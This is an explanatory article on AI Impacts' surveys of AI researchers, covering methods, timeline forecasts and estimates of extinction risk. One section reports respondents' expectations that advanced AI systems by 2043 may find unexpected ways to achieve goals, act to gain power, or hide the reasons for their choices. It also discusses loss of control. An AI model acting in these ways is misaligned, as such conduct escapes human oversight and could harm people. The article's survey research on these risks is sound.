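# AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI: Methods, Findings and Reception

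## What is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and how does it work?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which researchers who publish at leading AI venues estimate when machines will match human abilities and how that will affect humanity. Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its best-known result, from October 2023, the average forecast of 1,714 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Several steps in the survey's method, from choosing whom to email to the final curve-fitting, affect how one should read that result.

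Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves, that they survey AI researchers because companies and governments already make decisions that depend on how AI will develop, and because these researchers know the technology and how fast it has moved before. They also warn that the respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. Grace adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that people had often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction from it, and that a survey can check this assumption even if the respondents forecast badly.

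In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled experts about a machine able to do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Grace's team used a more demanding definition in 2016, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) points out that the easier definitions in earlier surveys should produce earlier dates, all else being equal. A later date in 2016 than in an older poll therefore doesn't by itself show that experts had grown more sceptical.

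### The four waves

Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first wave with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. For each of the three published waves, the team looked for the email addresses of researchers who had published papers at selected venues the previous year, and wrote to them individually. The first two waves drew on NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018) and ICML, the two big machine learning conferences. In 2023 the team added a third machine learning conference (ICLR), two conferences that cover AI more broadly (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

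| Wave | Venues | Contacted | Answered | Response rate | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | A reward of unstated size | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, July 2018 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% | None reported | AI Impacts website, August 2022; same journal, October 2025 |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% | $50 | Preprint, January 2024; same journal, October 2025 |
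| 2024 | Not reported | "Tens of thousands" | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No results found |

For the 2016 survey itself, Grace and colleagues report 352 responses from 1,634 authors (21.5%), but their comparison of respondents with non-respondents covers 406 respondents.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the team contacted only about half of the eligible authors that year, because it had agreed to split the pool at random with another group's survey. The 2023 survey had no such limit. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first ran a pilot, offering payment to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group. The invitation described the subject only as "the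 future of AI progress", and the team sent at least four reminders.

The 15% response rate for 2023 is a share of the addresses that worked; as a share of all 20,066 addresses, it would be 14%. Anyone who answered at least one question counts as a respondent. Including people who didn't finish makes less difference in 2023, when 95% of respondents finished, than in 2022, when 73% did. The response rate doesn't show whether the people who didn't respond hold different views.

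Expanding the survey from two venues to six could have changed the results even if no researcher had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found that their opinions closely matched those of the full sample. The new venues therefore do not seem to explain much of the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results.

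Baobao Zhang led a separate survey in 2019, published with colleagues in 2022, that readers sometimes mistake for one of the Expert Survey's waves. AI Impacts doesn't count it as one because Zhang's team reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI. Wording strongly affects answers, so differences between the 2019 results and those of the surveys before and after it could come from the questions alone.

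In July 2025, Grace wrote in the forum thread *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that the results of the 2024 wave "should be out soon". Three months later, they were still "coming soon" in the FAQ, which was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026. As of December 2026, the 2023 wave therefore appears to be the latest with published results, and its answers are more than three years old.

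### Two milestones, and what "feasible" means

The questionnaire defines human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, working unaided, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists once it would be possible to build machines that do any job better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents are told to leave out work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". FAOL could therefore arrive while hospitals are still full of human surgeons, as long as someone could build a machine that does the job better and more cheaply.

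On a natural reading, HLMI is at least as hard to reach as FAOL, because jobs consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet respondents have dated FAOL much later than HLMI in every published wave. Besides their definitions, the two questions differ in that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents also reach the FAOL question only after they have dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated and dated that too. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

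The survey applies a different standard to its narrow tasks, of which there were 39 in 2023, including folding laundry, fine-tuning a language model and writing a bestselling novel. A task counts as feasible if one of the labs with the most resources could get an AI to do it within a year, even if none chooses to. This makes the forecasts somewhat awkward to score. A working system proves that a task is feasible and suggests that it became so some months earlier. If no working system exists, the task may still be feasible, because well-funded labs may not have thought it worth a year's effort.

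### Who gets which questions

No respondent answers the whole questionnaire, because it would take far too long. Software assigns topics at random, and AI Impacts says that most questions are each shown to between 5% and 50% of respondents. A result can therefore be based on far fewer people than took the survey. The 2023 HLMI forecast is based on 1,714 answers and the FAOL forecast on 774. Each person estimated dates for four of the 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A question about the long-run effects of HLMI went to everyone and received 2,704 answers, while one about whether AI would speed up its own development received 299.

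Some questions have few answers mostly because they were shown to few people, not because people skipped them, as critics have sometimes assumed. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and the lowest rate was 90%. Because questions are assigned at random, each subset is a fair sample of the respondents, only with a wider margin of error. For a share near 50%, the usual 95% margin is about 2 percentage points with 2,704 answers and about 6 with 299. In 2016, when some tasks had as few as 24 answers, it would have been about 20, so small changes in single tasks since that wave are weak evidence of a real shift.

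The survey also randomly assigns each respondent one of two framings for the timing questions. Half get the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half get the fixed-years framing, in which they give the probability that it will have happened within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person keeps the same framing throughout to limit confusion. In principle, both framings measure the same beliefs, but the fixed-years framing has produced systematically later forecasts in each published wave.

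For HLMI the last of the three dates is 40 years and not 50. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) puts this down to a typo, which the team then kept in later waves so that answers would stay comparable. (The 2018 paper lists the years as 10, 25 and 50, but the questionnaire in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 for occupations.)

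### From three answers to a forecast year

Either framing produces three pairs per person, each made up of a number of years and a probability. For example, someone might think HLMI is 10% likely within 5 years, 50% likely within 20 and 90% likely within 50. The team then combines thousands of these pairs into one forecast.

1. It discards answers that make no sense or are incomplete. In 2023 this removed, among others, 555 answers in which the probability of a milestone having happened went down as time passed. "Never" stays in, as 100,000,000 years.
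2. It fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times, with one parameter for shape and another for scale. The cumulative curve F(t), the probability that the event has happened within t years, starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. The computer picks the shape and scale that make the sum of the squared gaps between F(t) and the person's stated probabilities as small as possible.
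3. For every future year it takes the plain mean of all the individual probabilities. Joined together, these means form the aggregate forecast, and the headline year is the one in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

The curves are needed because the raw answers cannot be averaged directly. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. Answers from different waves are also not directly comparable, since "in 20 years" meant 2036 to someone in 2016 and 2043 to someone in 2023.

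Step 3 has consequences that are easiest to see with two people. Suppose that both have the simplest kind of gamma curve, an exponential (a gamma with shape 1), and that Ana's median for HLMI is 10 years while Ben's is 100. Ana's probability that HLMI has arrived within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/10), and Ben's is 1 − 2^(−t/100). The mean of the two reaches 50% when

2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1,

which happens at about 26 years. The plain average of their medians is 55 years, more than twice as far away.

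At 26 years, Ana is about 84% sure that HLMI has arrived and Ben is about 16% sure, so the average is 50% even though neither of them would give that probability. The averaged curve reaches 10% after about 3 years, mostly because of Ana. It does not reach 90% until about year 232, when Ana has long been certain and any further rise depends on Ben.

One advantage of the method is that it limits the effect of extreme answers. If Ben changed his median from 100 years to 1,000, the averaged curve would cross 50% at about 49 years, whereas the average of the two medians would rise from 55 to 505. Tom Adamczewski (2024) found a similar effect in the actual data when he reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Among people asked when the chance of FAOL would reach 50%, the median answer was 70 years and the mean about 784,000. A few answers of "never",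 each counted as 100 million years, are enough to raise the mean that much.

The average of 1,714 probability curves passes 50% in 2047. That year is not the date a typical researcher expects, nor one on which researchers agree. They disagree especially sharply about FAOL. Adamczewski found that for the years 2080 and 2100 the individual curves fall into two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The shaded band around the aggregate forecast in the published charts is a 95% confidence interval for the mean, though it is easy to mistake for a range of opinion. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, although respondents were no closer to agreement. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

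Adamczewski also objects to the gamma curves. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and the fitting rule sometimes matches two of them while giving almost no weight to the third. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. However, the aggregate forecast barely changed when he replaced the gammas with more flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, so the choice of curve is not a good reason to distrust the headline year.

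The choice of average matters more. Taking the median of the individual probabilities for each year, instead of the mean, gives a more concentrated forecast, which starts lower than the mean and later overtakes it. Adamczewski prefers the median. He also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight because he thinks they concern nearly the same event. His combined forecast reaches 50% in 2073, about 26 years after the published HLMI date. He is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but rates his confidence in the median as "very low" and calls the mean reasonable.

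## When do AI researchers expect machines to outperform people?

The aggregate forecast for HLMI moved by one year in the six years between the 2016 and 2022 waves, then by 13 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 waves. The forecast for FAOL moved later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023.

| Year in which the aggregate forecast reaches | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | 2023 wave |
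|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% for FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% for FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

(The 2016 date for FAOL becomes 2138 if one counts from the unrounded figure of 122 years.)

Grace and colleagues tested how forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023 using the half of respondents who had the fixed-probabilities framing. After they trimmed the most extreme answers, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 12 years shorter in 2023, with a confidence interval from 8 to 17. The wait for FAOL was about 38 years shorter, but the size of that drop is very uncertain, with an interval from 13 to 62. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious possible cause, but the answers alone can't establish that.

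The early end of the HLMI forecast has hardly moved. In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. In the 2023 survey, it was a 10% chance by 2027. HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2025, which is consistent with the 2016 forecast.

Forecasts vary far more between individuals than between survey waves. Adamczewski tabulated the raw 2023 answers before any curve-fitting. Among respondents asked when HLMI would be 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years, and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. For FAOL, the middle 70% ranged from 20 to 200 years.

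### One question in two forms

In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (2040), while those given the fixed-years framing put it 34 years away (2057). The published figure of 24 years comes from averaging the two groups' curves.

The raw answers show the same thing. The fixed-years group gave a median probability of 30% for HLMI within 20 years and 50% within 40 years, while the other group's median for a 50% chance was 20 years.

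The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, compared the two framings for ten tasks from the 2016 survey. The fixed-years framing gave later forecasts for five tasks, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two.

Grace and colleagues noted in 2018 that forecasting researchers had seen such differences between question framings before, but had no clear guidance on which framing gives more accurate predictions, so the team averages the two. The published HLMI date therefore depends partly on the decision to give each framing to half the sample. The split can't explain the drop between 2022 and 2023, because the team divided the sample the same way both times. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected a shorter wait (34 years) than the combined 2022 sample did (37 years).

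### Every task, or every job?

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger and harder to explain. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Grace and colleagues suggest a few possible reasons but don't choose between them. Each can be roughly checked against the published numbers.

One is the assumption, attached only to the HLMI question, that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who thinks a war or a collapse might halt research should give a later date when nobody tells them to rule it out. But how likely would they have to think this is? If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, then for any year

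P(FAOL) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI, given no disruption).

Adamczewski's rerun of the published method puts FAOL at 20% in 2051, by which time HLMI has passed 50%. For the assumption of no disruption to explain this whole gap, the chance of no disruption could be at most about 40%. Respondents would then have to see, on average, a chance of about 60% or more of a disruption by 2051 serious enough to hold back automation. This calculation is rough, since it treats averages over many people as one person's beliefs. Still, that much pessimism seems unlikely, so the assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

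Another possible reason is that the questions leading up to FAOL end by asking respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Thinking about the hardest case could well lead them to give a later date for FAOL. However, much of the gap is already there before respondents reach that question. In 2016 the aggregate forecast put HLMI 45 years away, but the forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 years among people who had studied in Europe to 124 among those who had studied in North America. In 2023, too, the dates for surgeons and AI researchers both fell after the date for HLMI, even though HLMI would require machines to be better than people at every task, including those in surgery and AI research.

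The remaining explanation, the difference between tasks and jobs, seems the most likely main cause. "Every task" may bring to mind the short, well-defined work that AI researchers test systems on, while "AI researcher" brings to mind a whole person with judgement and responsibilities. Respondents may also have considered adoption when they thought about jobs, despite the instruction to ignore it. At least some careful readers do this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the reading that the question rules out. A proper test would remove the assumption about disruption, or the questions about jobs, for a random part of the sample, but the published waves kept both.

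A third estimate uses neither definition. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. If anything, it is probably too long, because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. But it only weakly supports the HLMI date, because nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

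### What happens when the two are combined

In the December 2024 reanalysis, Adamczewski showed the spread of individual answers, pooled the two milestones, took the median of the probabilities instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method (Adamczewski's rerun) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
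| Both pooled, median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Using flexible curves and a different rule for judging fit made almost no difference, so pooling and the median account for nearly all of the change from the published forecasts. Pooling puts the 50% date between the two published ones. Using the median shortens the tails, so the pooled forecast goes from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for the HLMI forecast and nearly 800 for the FAOL forecast.

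He also considered averaging odds instead of probabilities, which gives more weight to very confident answers. This failed because so many individual curves sit at practically 0% or 100% that the average collapses to one or the other. When he capped the extremes to make it work, he found that the published mean behaves roughly as if every answer below 10% were 10% and every answer above 90% were 90%. This discards a lot of the respondents' confidence, given that half of them had to give dates for exactly those two probabilities.

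Giving the answers about tasks and jobs equal weight is a choice, and a different weighting would give a different year. People who answer the two questions differently may not have a single belief for an average to recover, and Adamczewski accepts that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here. He replies that the original team already averages answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, so anyone who objects to pooling in principle should also object to 2047. This seems right, and it counts against treating either 2047 or 2073 as the definitive date. Adamczewski would rather people quote a range, from 20% by 2048 to 80% by 2103, along with the disagreement among respondents, a quarter of whom gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter more than 60%.

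### Narrow tasks

Forecasts for narrow tasks moved less than those for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and on average the 50% date came forward by one year. Because more than a year passed between the surveys, the average wait from survey to 50% date shrank by about two years. Most of the individual changes are too small to distinguish from noise. In the fixed-probabilities group, the wait became significantly shorter for seven of the 32 tasks and significantly longer for none. The clearest case was writing a bestselling novel, for which the wait fell by about six years.

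When Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, however, they found that 15 had moved later and only three earlier. The 18 tasks are apparently those charted in the 2018 paper. Part of the shift was unavoidable. In 2016 the 50% dates for beating the best players at Angry Birds, winning the World Series of Poker, folding laundry and beating the best StarCraft players all fell between 2019 and 2022. The team kept every task in the survey whether or not it thought AI had already managed it, and nobody answering in October 2023 could give a date before 2023, so those four forecasts could only move later.

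The three tasks whose forecasts moved earlier had looked the most distant in 2016: writing a bestselling novel (then 33 years away), matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition (34 years) and producing publishable mathematical theorems (43 years). Researchers had pushed back their forecasts for some games and physical tasks that were proving difficult, but brought forward those for writing and mathematics.

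### Who is answering

In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. The two groups hardly differed about the near future, and both expected truck driving to be automated in a little over ten years. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. The gap may well have narrowed, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2016 figure leaves out respondents who had studied in Europe, whose estimates fell between those of the other two groups. The aggregate date therefore depends to some extent on where respondents studied. Neither seniority nor number of citations made a significant difference in either wave.

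Forecasts could also change between waves because different people answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the only direct check, a 2019 survey that went back to the 2016 respondents. The researchers could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. As a group, these respondents moved their 50% date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but with 49 people only a very large change would have been significant.

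In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of 289 researchers, who gave 2060 as the date for an easier milestone than the main series used, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The survey found the same two patterns as the main series. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America, and the fixed-probabilities framing shortened timelines by 57%. No comparable panel covers 2022 to 2023, when the large shift happened.

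### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as "feasible" if a lab could do it within a year, so he compared the median forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI had publicly achieved a year later. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, while the forecasts implied about 9. Many of his judgments were subjective, so he gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the number achieved.

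He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

The experts predicted the overall pace fairly well, but were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks, and gave each a 31% chance, would have matched their score of 0.21. The experts did have some idea of the order, since AI had achieved half of the eight tasks they rated at 50% or more, against a quarter of the other 24. Levermore's method also rounds their probabilities down, which makes their forecasts look somewhat worse than they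 were. In his judgement, AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

The 2023 survey added a task in which AI must take a list of long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents expected AI to do this about 20 years after writing a bestselling novel. They also expected it later than HLMI, even though HLMI by definition includes the task. If AI writes the novel and solves the problem within a few years of each other, or in the opposite order, respondents misjudged mathematics relative to writing, even if they were right about the overall pace.

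Other tasks show how much depends on the exact wording:

- The Putnam task requires AI to do as well as "the best human entrants". The 2016 forecast gave it a 50% chance by about 2050. As Grace and colleagues mention, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2024. That makes 2050 look much too late, but Putnam is a university contest, and a silver medal is short of the best entrants.
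- The theorem task requires AI to prove publishable results "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Solving a famous problem that people had posed doesn't settle this.

One task arriving early doesn't refute a 50% forecast. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about half of the tasks should arrive before their 50% dates and about a tenth before their 10% dates. If a third arrive before their 10% dates, the forecasts were too late in general. Even then, counting each miss separately could mislead, because a single advance in language models can bring forward a dozen tasks at once. If writing and mathematics arrive early while robotics arrives late, respondents misjudged the order of progress rather than its speed. Early success in mathematics is good evidence that researchers misjudged mathematics, but weaker evidence that 2047 is too late for HLMI, because HLMI's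 date depends on the slowest task.

Other forecasts have nevertheless moved earlier since 2023. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for general AI on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the work they do now. Only 5% of US workers expect the same of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff are a much narrower group than the researchers surveyed, who had published at six venues, and handling 80% of one's own job is a far easier milestone than HLMI, so these answers don't show what date the survey would produce today.

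## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

In 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run impact of HLMI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Questions that asked more directly about extinction had medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The 2023 answers are the latest published in the series.

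The general question asked all respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good (such as "rapid growth in human flourishing") through neutral to extremely bad.

Each respondent also received one of three direct questions at random. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period:

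- The broad question asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause it.
- The loss-of-control question asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause it.
- The 100-year question was the broad question with a time limit of 100 years.

| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% | Mean in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ("extremely bad" impact of HLMI) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 14% |
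| Broad | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 15.7% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 20.5% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | Not asked |

### Why the median, mean and share differ

Suppose ten people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 40%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 9%, and four of the ten gave at least 10%. These figures are close to the survey's real results for the general question. If the most worried person moved from 40% to 90%, the mean would rise to 14%, while the median and the share who gave at least 10% would stay the same.

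Only two of the ten gave more than 10%, so it matters whether the share includes people who answered exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues describe their figures as "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. "At least" must be right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of people had answered more than 10%. A chart in the paper's appendix also labels the shares "10% or higher".

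The median is the best guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean gives every respondent's probability equal weight, and the team averages probabilities the same way to get its HLMI date of 2047. Quoting 2047 alongside the median risk of 5% therefore mixes two kinds of average. The comparable mean risk is 9% on the general question and between 14% and 19% on the direct ones. The share of respondents giving at least 10% shows how common serious worry is, but it counts an answer of 10% the same as one of 90%.

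### Answers that do not fit together

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader outcome. Yet the loss-of-control question's median was twice the broad question's, and its mean was about 3 percentage points higher. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in samples of this size. Perhaps respondents found a disaster easier to believe in when the question included a way for it to happen.

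The general question had the lowest mean, even though the same people answered it. If anything, its answers should have been the highest, because it assumes that HLMI exists and "extremely bad" could cover outcomes short of extinction or disempowerment. Some respondents may not count disempowerment as extremely bad, or may think that AI short of HLMI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. A simpler possibility is that having to divide 100% among five outcomes made them think harder about the other four.

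The time limit made little difference. The mean was 14.4% with it and 16.2% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Respondents may expect nearly all of the risk to come within the next century, which would fit their forecasts for HLMI, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

These inconsistencies also complicate the trend. Researchers probably did not become much less worried about extinction between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On the general question, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, and answers to the direct questions barely changed. Only 149 people answered the broad question in 2022, but a rough calculation from the spread of answers still puts the change in its mean between a fall of 3 points and a rise of 4.

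### Optimists who see a serious risk

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 58% of all respondents saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. Of the optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later waves, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

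In 2023, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone can hold this view and still think extinction is a real possibility, since the public may worry about the wrong things or for the wrong reasons.

### How suddenly, and with what kind of AI?

One reason to fear a catastrophe is that AI might improve too quickly for people to correct their mistakes. The survey asked respondents how likely this argument for an "intelligence explosion" was to be broadly correct: once AI does nearly all research and development, it speeds up its own improvement, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In all three waves, the median respondent gave it about an even chance.

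Respondents were more cautious about the period just after HLMI. The median chance of a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans in every profession, the median was 10% within two years and 60% within 30 years, up from 50% in 2016. Each 2023 figure comes from about 300 people.

In 2023, the team added questions about how likely at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Most respondents thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals (82%) and that some would often behave in ways that surprise people (69%). Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Grace and colleagues point out that this trait is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction.

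When asked about typical leading AI systems in 2028, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% thought the chance was better than even.

### What else worries them

Extinction was not the most common concern. The team asked 1,345 people in 2023 how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. These scenarios most often received "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

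| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when ranked by the share of respondents who felt extreme concern. This is consistent with the answers about extinction, because a scenario can deserve concern for being likely or for being terrible, and the question does not separate the two. Deepfakes already exist, so someone can rank them first and still give extinction a 5% chance. For the same reason, surveys that ask researchers about their worries, such as *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan,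 Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which covered more than 4,000 people, measure something different from surveys that ask for probabilities.

### Slower progress, or more safety research?

Researchers split almost evenly over how fast they would like AI to develop. In 2023, the team asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% the current speed and 38% somewhat or much faster. Only 5% chose "much slower", while 16% chose "much faster".

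Opinion may have shifted since the 2023 survey. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. But the 2023 question covered all AI projects and did not offer stopping as an answer, which may explain part of the difference between the results. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Because it is a petition, it doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree.

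Respondents agreed much more about safety research, which the survey defines as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than making it more capable. The share who thought society should prioritise it more was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Almost all of the rise came before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have caused most of it. The question also asked about priority relative to the current level. That level probably rose between 2016 and 2023, so people who answered "more" in 2023 were favouring a higher level than those who gave the same answer in 2016.

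Support was weaker when respondents were asked to compare safety with other research. They read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would do exactly what people tell it to, even where that differs from what they really want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. However, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

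### What other surveys found

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues used the same five kinds of impact and found a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes, less than half the figure in every wave of the main series. Its definition of HLMI was easier to meet, and respondents may have thought that a less capable machine would be less dangerous. The median for extremely good outcomes was 20%, the same as in 2016.

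*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Of the 327 respondents, from a target population of 6,323, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That threshold is lower than extinction, which might lead more people to agree, but the answers also depend on what respondents meant by "plausible". Two people who both think an event 5% likely could disagree about whether it is plausible. If respondents took the word to mean a chance of roughly 10% or more, the result is close to the 41% who gave at least 10% on the 100-year question.

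The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that asked for actual probabilities. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, report these median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
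| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

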